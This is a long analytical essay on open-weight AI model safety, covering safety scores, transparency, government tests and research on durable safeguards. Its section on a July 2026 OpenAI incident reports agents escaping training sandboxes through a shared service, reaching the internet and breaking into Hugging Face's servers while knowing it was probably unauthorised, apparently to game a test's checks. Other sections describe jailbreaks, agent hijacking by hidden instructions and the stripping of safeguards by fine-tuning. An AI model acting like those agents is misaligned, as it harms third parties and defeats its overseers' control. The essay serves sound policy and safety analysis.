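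But the model leaves out much of what makes open weights difficult. It has one general-purpose developer, so a rule cannot drive out a competitor or keep one from entering. Safety is a single number that the regulator can measure and enforce perfectly, and customers pay more for a safer product. In the simple version, the specialist can only add safety, whereas a real user can fine-tune a model to remove its refusals. Nobody in the game is a criminal, and harm to outsiders does not reduce either player's payoff.

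The model also assumes that the developer shares in the specialist's revenue, which a developer that gives its weights away usually does not. Without a share, the developer in the model would spend nothing on safety unless the law required it. OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss suggest that other motives, such as reputation or concern about misuse, can matter too. The model is useful as a warning about weak rules for the companies that adapt AI, but it doesn't show whether a threshold for model developers would favour large ones.

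### Trading antitrust protection for open weights

A government could give leading laboratories a reason to publish weights instead of exempting open developers from a burden. *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (October 2026), a paper from the Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank, suggests a way to do this using antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors.

The leading laboratories want to cooperate on security threats, including distillation and the theft of their models, and are asking Congress for a safe harbour that would protect them from antitrust liability for doing so. Amodei also wrote in his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), that some forms of coordination on the pace of AI were legally difficult and would need government support. The Manhattan Institute proposes granting the safe harbour on the condition that any laboratory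 using it release capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once the models have passed independent risk evaluations.

Some argue that many developers choose Chinese models because American companies release weights irregularly, so nobody can plan around the next release. If American companies released weights on a schedule, developers could plan, and several hosting companies could offer the same American model. Competition between those hosts would push its price towards the cost of computing.

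This safe harbour would protect the laboratories that cooperate, but it would not protect a small open developer from a lawsuit or a testing requirement. It would mainly benefit companies that build products on other people's models, because they could choose from more models at lower prices. Ai2 or Mistral might find it harder to attract users if Anthropic and Google regularly gave away better models than theirs.

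The trade also carries risks at the frontier. Laboratories allowed to discuss security might use those discussions to coordinate on prices or releases, so the legal protection would have to be narrow. The scheme also depends on what counts as a "capable" model. If a two-year-old model qualified, a laboratory would get valuable legal protection in return for giving up very little. If the laboratory had to publish something close to its best model, it might decline the offer, or the model might fail the risk evaluation.

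## What open and closed developers do about safety

Outsiders can see whether a developer tested a model for dangerous skills and what it published about the results, though they can rarely see its motives. Several groups have compiled records of this testing and reporting for both open and closed developers. The records support part of the accusation that open developers neglect safety, but some closed developers have poor records too.

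### How nine companies scored

The broadest comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026). The institute, a non-profit that campaigns for tighter control of advanced AI, collected evidence on nine companies from public documents and a questionnaire until 3 June. Seven outside experts graded each company in six areas, using 37 indicators, and the institute averaged their grades. On its scale, 4.0 is an A and anything below 0.7 is an F.

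| Company | Country | Known for | Overall score | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | Closed models | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B- |
| OpenAI | US | Closed models | 2.28 | C+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | US | Closed models | 2.01 | C+ | C | C |
| Meta | US | Open models | 1.32 | D+ | D- | C- |
| Z.ai | China | Open models | 0.88 | F | C- | D- |
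| Alibaba Cloud | China | Open models | 0.87 | F | C- | D- |
| xAI | US | Closed models | 0.65 | D- | F | D |
| DeepSeek | China | Open models | 0.47 | F | D- | F |
| Mistral | France | Open models | 0.33 | F | F | F |

The four companies known for closed models average 1.90, and the five known for open models average 0.77. These labels are rough, because several of the companies release some models openly and keep others closed.

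The scores divide almost as clearly by country. The American companies average 1.78 and the Chinese ones 0.74. With only nine companies, it is impossible to say whether country or openness matters more, because all three Chinese companies release weights and four of the five American ones are known for closed models. Mistral, a French company, came last, which suggests that being Chinese is not the whole explanation for low scores. Being open is not the whole explanation either, since Meta scored twice as high as Elon Musk's xAI. Meta also rose from sixth place to fourth since the previous edition. But it launched a closed model, Muse Spark, in April, before the institute stopped collecting evidence, so its score may partly reflect what it did while becoming less open.

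Company size explains the scores less well than either factor. Alibaba is one of the largest companies in China and Z.ai is much smaller, yet their scores differ by only 0.01. Meta is much richer than Anthropic but scored half as much. A lack of money does not seem to limit safety work at companies that can afford to train a leading model. The index cannot show whether it limits small developers, because the institute did not grade any, including Ai2 and EleutherAI. It did not grade Moonshot either.

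Leaders' attitudes may matter more. The reviewers complained that Mistral's leaders consistently downplay the risks of the most advanced AI, and they found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI. But the index partly measures attitudes, since one of its six areas is how seriously a company plans for AI that could threaten humanity's survival. A developer that thinks this danger is imaginary will score badly there even if it checks carefully for fraud or bias. Anthropic and OpenAI received a D+ in this area, Google DeepMind a D, and all the others an F.

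The gap between open and closed developers also exists partly because some safety measures are only possible with closed models. The institute credits OpenAI with regularly reporting on malicious users it has stopped, which no developer could do for people running downloaded weights on their own computers.

Risk assessment is a fairer test, because a developer can examine a model before release whether or not it plans to publish the weights. OpenAI did this for gpt-oss. In the Future of Life Institute's score table, Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral all received an F for risk assessment, and xAI was the only closed developer to score nearly as low. Some of the four may have run tests they did not publish, but people deciding whether to rely on their models still have little evidence to judge them by. These grades are the best evidence in the index that large open developers do too little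 about safety.

Z.ai and Alibaba each received a C- on harms that AI already causes, just below OpenAI and Google DeepMind and well above Meta. Reviewers noted that Alibaba's models did better than expected on safety benchmarks and the company disclosed more than its peers about its models' tendency to misbehave. The two companies seem to pay more attention to everyday harms than to catastrophic ones.

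### Safety frameworks

A safety framework sets out which dangerous abilities a company will look for in its models and what it will do if it finds them. All four companies known for closed models have published one, but of the five known for open models, only Meta has. The Future of Life Institute found none at Z.ai, Alibaba or DeepSeek, and advised Mistral to publish a full one.

Two of these companies, Mistral and Z.ai (then called Zhipu), had promised to publish a framework for severe risks before the next AI summit when they signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul in May 2024. Breaking a public promise about safety is better evidence of neglect than never having made one. The reviewers also thought that Z.ai's and Alibaba's grades owed more to Chinese regulation than to the companies' own choices. They wrote that leaving safety entirely to the government amounts to "complete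 passivity" as a plan for highly advanced AI.

The published frameworks, however, are weaker than they look. Some set no measurable limits or leave unclear who has the authority to stop a release. OpenAI's leaders can overrule its safety advisory group. At Google DeepMind, the reviewers could not tell which internal body could halt a model without the executives' agreement. The four highest-scoring companies, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, have all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause if their models came close to certain dangers. Some now make a pause conditional on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described this as a sign that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a durable replacement.

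Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and one of the seven reviewers, said that companies used to promise to release systems only with suitable safety measures, and now plan to release them "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". That is a harsh reading of a conditional pledge, but the criticism applies mostly to closed developers. DeepSeek avoids it only because it has never published a safety framework that it could weaken. A company that publishes its rules gives outsiders a standard to hold it to, which is very useful even if the company later weakens those rules.

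### What developers disclose

*AI Safety Index* reviewers had to rely heavily on what companies reveal, so a company could score badly just for being secretive. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), from a team led by Stanford researchers, scores companies on how much they tell the public about how they built a model, what it can do and how people use it.

Stanford HAI, the university's institute for AI research, concluded that openness does not guarantee transparency, and described the open developers DeepSeek and Meta as "quite opaque". People cannot tell from a model's weights which dangers the developer checked for or what it found.

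Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* covers thirteen companies. Seven submitted reports on their own models, and the researchers had to compile reports for the other six. Three of those six (Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral) are known for open models and three (Anthropic, Midjourney and xAI) for closed ones, so open and closed developers were about equally reluctant to submit reports. Two start-ups, AI21 Labs and Writer, submitted reports while Alibaba, which had far more staff, did not, so the task can't be too much for a small company.

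The kind of customers a company has seems to make a larger difference. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports that the four companies selling mainly to other businesses were considerably more transparent than the other nine. They earned about five times as many points on average for transparency about the data, labour and computing that go into a model. One likely reason is that corporate customers ask for documentation before they sign a contract, and people who download free weights don't have that leverage.

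The index is only loosely connected to safety. It also covers subjects such as energy use, about which ten of the thirteen companies disclosed nothing important. A company could also document a dangerous model thoroughly and still release it. The researchers scored one model per company. For Mistral they chose Mistral Medium 3, which is closed, so its score is a poor guide to how Mistral documents its open releases.

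### What government testers found

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests the models themselves. In September 2025 it compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 sets of tests. NIST summarised the results in *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*.

One test used a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request so that a model answers something it would normally refuse. DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Another test measured how often AI agents were hijacked by instructions hidden in material they read, such as an email. Agents built on the same DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely as agents built on leading American models to follow the hidden instructions instead of their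 user's. During this simulated test, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away passwords.

The hijacking result is more damaging for DeepSeek than its weak refusals, which a developer might excuse by saying that anyone with the weights can remove refusals anyway. People running an email agent want to keep its protection against hijacking, because they are the victims if it fails. DeepSeek therefore had good reason to build that protection well, for its users' sake and its own.

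The testers had a political assignment, though, because President Trump's AI Action Plan directed CAISI to evaluate Chinese models. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, used the findings to call reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". The American group also included gpt-oss, whose weights anyone can download, so the evaluation compared American with Chinese models more than it compared open with closed ones.

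A later evaluation shows how much Chinese open developers differ. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes tests of the model that Hugging Face used to investigate its break-in. None of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks worked on it. When CAISI used software to search for new attacks tailored to each model, GLM-5.2 resisted longer than the other open models, but not as long as the American closed ones. It also refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when CAISI used the best available jailbreak.

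GLM-5.2's safeguards had large gaps elsewhere. CAISI gave it ten tasks that involved building working attacks on a web browser's software, without stating a malicious purpose, and it refused none of them. It answered sensitive questions about biology less often than other Chinese models, but much more often than the American ones. CAISI measured whether the model answered and in how much detail, but didn't check whether the answers were right.

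These comparisons put open models at a disadvantage that has little to do with their developers' safety efforts. CAISI tested the American models' safeguards through their commercial services, with the filters that the public gets. It downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers without those filters, and it warned that Z.ai's own service might have given different results. That is the right way to test the risk of a criminal running the model privately, but it is less useful for judging how responsibly Z.ai runs its own service.

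Z.ai had published no results of its own on hacking ability, hijacking or safeguards, only on how capable the model was. Lack of money does not explain this well. According to CAISI, the company had revenue of $105 million in 2025 and a stock-market value of about $65 billion in July 2026. Complying with the law in the earlier examples, costing $3 million a year, would have taken roughly 3% of that revenue. It is also odd that Z.ai built a fairly sturdy model and published nothing to show it. One possible explanation is that its customers compare coding scores and rarely ask about safeguards.

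### Moonshot's change of course

The Chinese developer Moonshot changed its conduct within a few months. CAISI's late 2025 evaluation of its Kimi K2 Thinking model reported on skills, censorship and downloads, but not on safeguards. Moonshot opened Kimi K3 as a service on July 16, 2026, and promised to release the weights by July 27. That gave outsiders time to examine the model while Moonshot could still withhold the weights.

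*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to build attacks or break into simulated networks. On a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours to break into, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, and all 32 in one attempt out of ten. GLM-5.2 averaged 11 steps and the best American models 28.5. The network had no active defenders, and the testers had deliberately left a route through it, so real companies would usually be harder to attack.

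Moonshot released the weights anyway. Whether that was careless depends on which models Kimi K3 is compared with. It was well behind closed models. In another test, on 41 flaws in a browser's software, it never managed to run arbitrary code on the target, the most serious result, while the best models did so for about 20 of the flaws. But closed services can block such requests, and the testers had turned off the American models' filters to measure their full ability. Kimi K3 was clearly better at hacking than GLM-5.2, the best hacking model anyone could already download. Moonshot does not appear to have published any reasoning about that added risk.

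Three months later, Moonshot said it had reduced the offensive hacking abilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reported that the company had cut hacking data before releasing the weights. If the reduction is real, this step was more costly than the earlier one, because customers might pay for those abilities, and that makes it evidence of Moonshot's motives that is hard to fake. The claim is Moonshot's own, and independent testers would have to confirm it.

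Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as Kimi K3 with much more training on top, so leaving out hacking data probably only limited what the new training added and did not erase what K3 already knew. The same post reports that the model scored 65.7% on a test of difficult programming tasks, just behind Claude Opus 5.5, and hacking requires many of the same skills. K3's weights also remain available. Moonshot may have acted mainly to reassure US officials, who had considered action against Chinese models that summer. Even so, it did restrain the model, and it would not have known what to cut if it had paid no attention to safety.

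### Safety tools and stripped models

Some open developers contribute to safety by publishing tools that work on other people's models, which neither index captures well. By August 2024 Ai2 had released several of these:

- WildTeaming collects tricks that real users have invented to get around refusals, and combines them into new ones. Ai2 reported that it found up to 4.5 times as many distinct successful attacks as earlier systems. It used the results to build 262,000 training examples that any developer can use to make a model more resistant.
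- WildGuard is a small model that checks conversations. It judges whether the user's request was harmful, whether the answer was harmful, and whether the model refused.
- PolygloToxicityPrompts contains 425,000 prompts in 17 languages for testing whether a model produces abusive text. Most earlier research of this kind had used only English.

Ai2 also set up a safety committee and a review board for its own research. It does this on a non-profit's budget, which makes the silence of richer open developers harder to excuse. However, OLMo is not powerful enough to need the same tests as a frontier model.

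EleutherAI has mostly contributed research materials. It published copies of its Pythia models saved throughout training, as well as the finished versions, so that researchers can see when a behaviour first appears. It also maintains free software for running standard tests on language models.

Large companies have published safety tools too. Meta's Llama Guard and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard are classifiers, models that label a request or an answer as safe or unsafe, and Nvidia has released similar ones. Whoever runs OpenAI's classifier can write the rules it applies. ROOST, a non-profit whose backers include OpenAI and Google, worked with OpenAI on that model and builds free safety software for online platforms. With tools like these, a small hosting company can give an open model some of the filtering a closed service has, but a criminal running the model at home will not install them.

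However, Özcan and colleagues reported thousands of models on Hugging Face with their safeguards stripped. Stripping safeguards is therefore common, but the number of stripped models is a poor measure of harm. One person can upload the same altered model in a dozen file sizes, and many people want a model without refusals because other models have refused their harmless requests. The number is also weak evidence that the original developers were negligent, since hundreds of the stripped models are versions of gpt-oss, which OpenAI had tested.

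Clem Delangue, chief executive of Hugging Face, which hosts the stripped models, said in July that AI safety "won't be solved by any single company working in secret", in a statement published by OpenAI (2026). His own company could act openly, for instance by refusing to host stripped versions of the models most useful for hacking. Uploaders could move to other sites, but casual users would have to search for the models there.

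### Developers who build on other people's models

Many developers build products around models that someone else has published. The best study of how they handle safety, *AI Safety in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (2025), found that they worry about it more than they act on it. Gao, Zahedi and colleagues interviewed 16 developers for about an hour each, surveyed another 86, and compared their worries with 874 reported incidents in which AI had caused or nearly caused harm.

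The developers were generally well aware of safety problems and worried about data leaks, bad model behaviour and misuse. Their safety practices were often inadequate, especially at the start of a project, when they were preparing and choosing a model. Some monitored their systems or consulted experts, but their thoroughness varied widely. They mainly blamed a lack of concrete guidance, but also complained of poor documentation from the models' makers.

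This is some evidence against the claim that such developers do not care. Better documentation could partly help a developer who worries about biased answers but picks a model without checking it for bias. The secrecy of companies such as DeepSeek and Meta also does more harm than it first appears, because everyone who builds on their models lacks the information they withhold.

Gao and colleagues had no comparison group of developers who work only with closed models, and people who agree to an hour's interview about safety may care about it more than most developers do. When participants talked about superintelligent machines replacing humans, the interviewers steered them back to more ordinary risks, so we can learn little from the findings about how these developers think about catastrophes.

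Paris and colleagues noted that some open-source contributors do not feel responsible for other people's misuse of their work. These contributors can still be careful engineers, so their attitude leads to neglect only where misuse is the main danger, as it is with hacking and biology.

### When a closed developer lost control

In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems while OpenAI was measuring their hacking skills. None of the models had public weights, and the one mainly responsible was an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release. OpenAI's own account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), shows that the trouble had started two months earlier.

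OpenAI trained its models inside sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that were supposed to have no connection to the internet. The sandboxes could reach one shared service, which supplied software packages. On 12 May an agent left a note there asking other agents for a missing file, and agents gradually began using the service as a message board. By 26 May one of them had found a way to reach the internet through it. An internal team noticed some of this in late May. But the leaders who dealt with an outage in early July did not understand its significance, so OpenAI rebuilt the service, accidentally wiping the messages, and resumed testing.

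In the test, ExploitGym, agents had to break into software and retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks. Agents stuck on those tasks rebuilt the message board within days, got back onto the internet and looked for the answers elsewhere. On 10 July one of them found Hugging Face passwords left exposed online. The next day agents used two previously unknown flaws to run their own commands on Hugging Face's servers. Some agents acknowledged in their written reasoning that this was probably unauthorised, but went ahead.

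Most of them already had the right answers. They had read that the test also checked how an agent found its answer, and were trying to pass that check. OpenAI's version of the test did not include that check, so the break-in did not improve their scores.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion first and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI's alarms went off on 19 July, the same day that agents gained control of one of its research clusters, and the company connected their activity to the break-in the next day. It seems fair to call OpenAI negligent, as critics would reasonably have called a small open developer that ignored early warnings for six weeks and then learned that its models had attacked another company.

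OpenAI's response was more impressive. It disclosed its role within two days of the first alarm, asked two outside research groups to investigate, and published a long technical report in August. It also paused parts of its training for two weeks, and Kahn reported that some of its largest training runs were still on hold in mid-August. These pauses could have set it back in a close race with competitors.

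Keeping the weights private helped at this stage because OpenAI could deactivate the model, encrypt it and stop its own researchers from using it. If it had already published the weights, other people would have kept running the model. But keeping the weights private had not prevented the break-in. The models did the damage on OpenAI's own computers, without any misuse by outsiders, before OpenAI had to decide whether to release them.

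An open developer training an equally capable model would face the same danger, and OpenAI expects open models to reach that level soon. It is hard to know whether Z.ai or DeepSeek would notice the danger or tell anyone about it. The Future of Life Institute credited Z.ai with some useful preparation for incidents but found no clear way for its staff to report them.

The incident also suggests that the extra testing demanded of open developers could be hard to do safely. OpenAI had deliberately switched off the filters because an evaluation of dangerous skills has to measure what a model can do without them. A small laboratory running the same test would need a secure facility and people to monitor it the whole time. OpenAI had far more of both than any start-up, but it still took a week to notice that its models were inside another company's servers.

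## Whether safeguards can last in a downloadable model

Anyone who has a model's weights can undo its safety training by training the model further. Some of the apparent neglect among open developers is therefore a technical problem that more care would not solve.

Researchers have tried to build lasting safeguards by leaving dangerous material out of the training data, training the model to resist tampering, or confining dangerous knowledge to a part of the model that the developer deletes before release. They usually measure a safeguard by how much further training it withstands, counted in steps (small adjustments of the weights) or tokens (words or pieces of words).

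### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

A model that never read about a subject has no hidden knowledge of it to recover. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), from EleutherAI and the UK's AI Security Institute, tested this idea using biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself.

Their filter had two stages. Software first searched each document for words on a list of suspicious terms and passed any document that contained fewer than two, which cleared more than nine in ten. A small language model, trained on nearly 200,000 labelled examples, then classified the rest. The strictest version skipped the second stage and removed every document the word list had caught, about 8% of the total.

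O'Brien and colleagues then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder of two biology tests, and their scores in unrelated subjects did not fall. The team then trained the models on 305 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out, over 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this training more than ten times as long as models that had only the best existing safeguards added after training. They also did not regain the missing knowledge when the team fine-tuned them on ordinary encyclopedia text. The same fine-tuning quickly weakened the other safeguards, so honest users may remove a model's protections without meaning to.

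Filtering is cheap for anyone who trains a model from scratch. It took less than 1% of the computing used for training, or about a day and a half on 80 Nvidia H100 chips, which costs roughly $11,500 at $4 per chip-hour. EleutherAI developed the filters on donated chips. But a developer has to filter before training, and may discover a mistake only at the end of a long and expensive run. Most small developers fine-tune another developer's weights, so they cannot use the method.

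Undoing the filtering is cheaper still. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) put the computing cost of reversing the *Deep Ignorance* safeguard at less than $100, excluding the cost of finding suitable text. O'Brien and colleagues conceded that 10,000 steps is not very much, but thought that getting the text might be the main obstacle. They used harmless biology material and tests that other researchers had spent over $200,000 making, and truly dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble. Their hope is reasonable, but they did not test it.

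The obstacle is already small for protein language models, which biologists use and which learn from the sequences of proteins instead of from text. Some developers leave viruses out of the training data as a precaution. Maiwald and colleagues, several of whom work at the AI Security Institute, trained such models with and without viral proteins. As the models grew, the filtered ones improved only 36% as much as the unfiltered ones at predicting the effects of mutations in viruses, but 99% as much for other proteins. But restoring the lost abilities cost under $80 even in the largest model, which had 3 billion weights, and most of the relevant data is public.

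The cost rose with model size, starting at about $15 for a model with 650 million weights. If it kept rising in proportion, restoring a model with a trillion weights would cost around $26,000. Although this extrapolation is very rough, a cost of that order would deter a hobbyist but not a state.

Removing individual words and phrases from training data may work better than removing whole documents. Rathi and Radford (2026) tested this in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, using medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject. Their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion weights, did only as well on medical text as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing. When whole documents were removed instead, the fraction was about one-thirtieth. They also found that a model could learn to refuse medical questions even when medicine had been filtered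 out of its training data, which had been in doubt.

Both studies found that filtering had a larger effect on larger models, but their results differed on how well the effect lasts. As model size increased, the training needed to restore the knowledge, as a share of the original training, fell in Rathi and Radford's experiments and rose in those of Maiwald and colleagues.

Removing only some of the relevant training data may achieve nothing. OpenAI roughly halved the amount of some biology data for gpt-oss, and *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* reports that the model's biology scores were about what one would expect without the cut. Filtering also seems to work better for removing knowledge than for preventing behaviour. It has sometimes been easier to get abusive text from models trained without it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*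 points out that it is unclear whether filtering could remove the ability to attack computers without also removing the ability to defend them. Filtering is the most durable safeguard available, but its best results are in biology, and most of the alarm over the open models of 2026 has been about hacking.

### Training models to resist tampering

Developers can also add safeguards after a model's main training. Some methods simulate tampering and adjust the weights so that the model still refuses harmful requests afterward. Others disrupt the model's internal processing of harmful requests so that it cannot produce a coherent answer.

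Inventors of these defences often report that they withstand thousands or tens of thousands of steps. When other researchers tested them, the best held for only several hundred, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. Each team chose its own tests, so the results are hard to compare.

In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) built a common test that subjected 21 open-weight models to nine kinds of tampering, with up to 40 settings for most combinations of model and tampering method. A grading program scored the answers to harmful requests from 0, for a refusal or a useless reply, to 1, for full and convincing compliance. They counted only tampering that preserved at least 90% of the model's score on a general-knowledge test, because a model that complies but has lost its abilities is little use to a criminal.

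Every model failed. The worst score after tampering was above 0.74 for all 21, including five with added defences. These are the results for one model, Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion weights, and two of its defended versions:

| Version | General knowledge before tampering | Worst harmfulness after tampering |
|---|---|---|
| No added defence | 0.45 | 0.88 |
| CRL (disrupts the processing of harmful requests) | 0.45 | 0.87 |
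| TAR (rehearses tampering) | 0.18 | 0.76 |

TAR achieved a modest improvement by damaging the model so badly that no company would choose the result over the original. Some of the drop in measured knowledge came from the model not following the required answer format, but it also got many more questions wrong.

Hossain and colleagues themselves then applied seven published defences to three models. Four of the seven made almost no difference on the two models for which they give a comparison. Two others cut the Llama models' knowledge scores from around 0.4 to below 0.1 but still left them largely compliant after tampering. Most of the tested models had 8 billion weights or fewer, but two larger ones, with 32 and 70 billion, were just as easy to alter.

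The defences worked better against weak tampering. With tuned settings, one called Booster reduced the harmfulness score of Alibaba's Qwen3 from 0.56 to 0.07 after a short round of training in which only 2% of the examples were harmful. This protection might benefit a hospital that fine-tunes a model on its own records and accidentally includes a few harmful examples, but someone determined to remove the model's refusals would train it for longer.

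A small laboratory can afford to try most of these methods, because the code is free and works on a finished model. TAR is an exception because it needs so much computing, which is partly why O'Brien and colleagues left it out of their comparison. The bigger drawback of the other methods is that they may make the model less capable. At present, a developer that skips these defences gives up very little protection against deliberate misuse, so skipping them is weak evidence of neglect.

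### Putting dangerous knowledge in a removable part

A developer that filters training data must choose whether to leave out virology, which a vaccine company may need the model to cover. Training one model with virology and another without it would mean paying for training twice.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, propose a way around this. Most of them work at the company AE Studio, and two at Anthropic. Their method, called GRAM, works as follows:

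1. The developer adds a small module to the network for each sensitive subject, alongside a much larger core.
2. When the model trains on a virology paper, the virology module always learns from it. The core learns from it only some of the time, half the time in the main experiment.
3. When the model trains on ordinary text, the core always learns. Now and then a random module is active too, so that the core gets used to working with or without it.
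4. Before release, the developer deletes the modules for subjects it does not want to share.

The main experiment used a model with 800 million weights and modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language, which stood in for a company's private code. Deleting a module removed knowledge of its subject about as well as filtering would have, and barely reduced general ability. The removal also withstood further training much better than "unlearning", in which a developer tries to erase knowledge from a finished model. In tests on models of up to 5 billion weights, deletion removed more ability from larger models, as filtering had.

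Training the model takes no more computing than training an ordinary model of the same kind. Producing the experiment's five versions by filtering would have taken five training runs. The saving helps a company that wants to sell the full model to approved customers and publish a reduced one. A non-profit that plans to publish a single model saves no computing, because filtering would also take only one training run.

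GRAM might still help the non-profit cope with incomplete labelling. A developer has to identify the virology papers before it can remove them, and will miss some. Roland and colleagues tested this by leaving half the data unlabelled. On the subjects it was supposed to lack, the filtered model did as well as an ordinary model that had completed 85% of its training. The GRAM model did only as well as one that had completed 60%, apparently because training on unlabelled virology papers mostly changed the virology module. That is a clear improvement, but still far from ignorance of those subjects. In small models, though, much of the score probably reflects general command of language.

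There is less evidence on tampering for GRAM than for *Deep Ignorance*. Roland and colleagues allowed an attacker about half a million tokens of further training, roughly 1/600 of what O'Brien and colleagues allowed, and they expect partial recovery with substantially more training. They also do not know whether the separation survives the later stages of training that turn a raw model into a chatbot. Putting GRAM into a commercial model would take significant engineering work, which may be a greater obstacle for a small laboratory than the computing power required.

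Other groups are working on the same idea. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes an earlier method that also worked well with mislabelled data, though it required extra computing. *Pristine Models* (2026) applies a detachable module to image generators, and finds that separating unsafe content during training works better than removing it afterwards. This could matter for sexual images of real people, where open models add considerable risk.

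*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) presents a method for removing hazardous knowledge from a model after its main training. The method moves the knowledge into newly added parts, which the developer then deletes. If the removal proves durable, it could help small developers who build on other people's weights, since they cannot filter the original training data.

In the July statement Anthropic published, Amodei mentioned modular training as a possible way to make open-weight models safer. He was promoting his own company's research, but the suggestion is some evidence against the charge that Anthropic wants to get rid of open models.

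### OpenAI's worst-case estimate

Even if no safeguard reliably lasts, a developer can find out how dangerous the model would be without one. In 2025, OpenAI did this for gpt-oss by making private versions that no longer refused harmful requests and training them to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, the paper on these tests, assumes an attacker with expertise and a computing budget of at least $1 million, but without the means to build such a model from scratch.

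According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI asked whether an attacker could bring the model up to the level of danger that the company calls "High." In biology, that means giving novices meaningful help in creating known threats. OpenAI also asked whether the release would significantly advance what open models could already do in biology.

For the first question, OpenAI's main point of comparison was o3, its own closed model, which it had rated below High. For the second, it used DeepSeek's R1, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3.

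The altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the others. It generally beat the other open models, though often only slightly. On tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, it scored about 3 to 5 points higher than R1 with web access. Extra training hardly improved its hacking, and none of the models could break into the simulated networks without hints. OpenAI concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological capability but would not significantly advance the frontier, and its internal safety group agreed that the model did not reach High.

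On a set of written questions about creating biological threats, the public version of gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer. After OpenAI removed the refusals, the model scored higher than the human experts. A developer that tested only the version it planned to publish would have learned almost nothing about the risk.

OpenAI acknowledged that the comparison was uneven. It did not give the rival open models the same extra training, so it probably underestimated them and overstated how much gpt-oss added. But it also used limited training data and simple tools, so a skilled attacker might have got more out of gpt-oss than OpenAI did. The hacking results have also quickly become outdated. By the following summer, Kimi K3 was completing about half the steps of an attack on a simulated company network, though in a different test.

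METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed the method beforehand and made 17 recommendations. Under OpenAI's terms, METR could propose only changes that the company could make within 14 business days using data it could obtain, so a reviewer could not have recommended extending the study by three months, for example. The review covered how OpenAI tested the model. OpenAI still made the release decision itself, which is what Özcan and colleagues objected to.

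O'Brien and colleagues also criticized several large developers, including OpenAI, for saying that they filter harmful material from their training data without explaining precisely what they removed or how they checked that the filtering worked. Without those details, outsiders cannot learn much from a failure like the one with gpt-oss.

Few small laboratories could repeat OpenAI's whole study. The computing alone might cost $1 million, and they would also have to pay biologists. OpenAI commissioned new laboratory questions from scientists with doctorates and had 12 others answer them to set a human standard. But a small laboratory could do a more modest version, since the *TamperBench* software is free and the four rounds of tampering in *Deep Ignorance* took about 17 hours on two chips.

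The large open developers have no such excuse. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) identifies gpt-oss as the only frontier open-weight model whose developer was known to have reported this kind of test before release. Nobody knows how to stop people from removing a model's refusals, but a developer can report what the model can do without them.

### When the missing knowledge comes from elsewhere

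Even a perfect filter on training data only controls what a model learns from that data. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions and gave their filtered models a short passage containing each answer. The models then did well, though they had not been trained on the subject. Adding a safeguard that disrupts how the models process such topics stopped them from using the passage. But no combination of defences held when the team supplied the passage and also trained the model further.

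This may matter less than it seems. Someone who can find the right passage can also read it, so the model adds little by repeating it. The danger is greater if the model can search through hundreds of papers, recognise the important ones and explain how they fit together. Human experts are better than beginners at finding answers to specialist questions online, and the same may be true of models. If so, a model without specialist knowledge would remain a poor assistant even with a search engine. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* reported no known direct test of this in large models.

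A more capable model might also work out some of the missing knowledge from harmless material. Language models can sometimes combine facts scattered across their training data to reach a conclusion that no single document contains. The filtered models in these experiments had at most 6.9 billion weights and were weak even for their size, so they are a poor guide to what a frontier model could infer.

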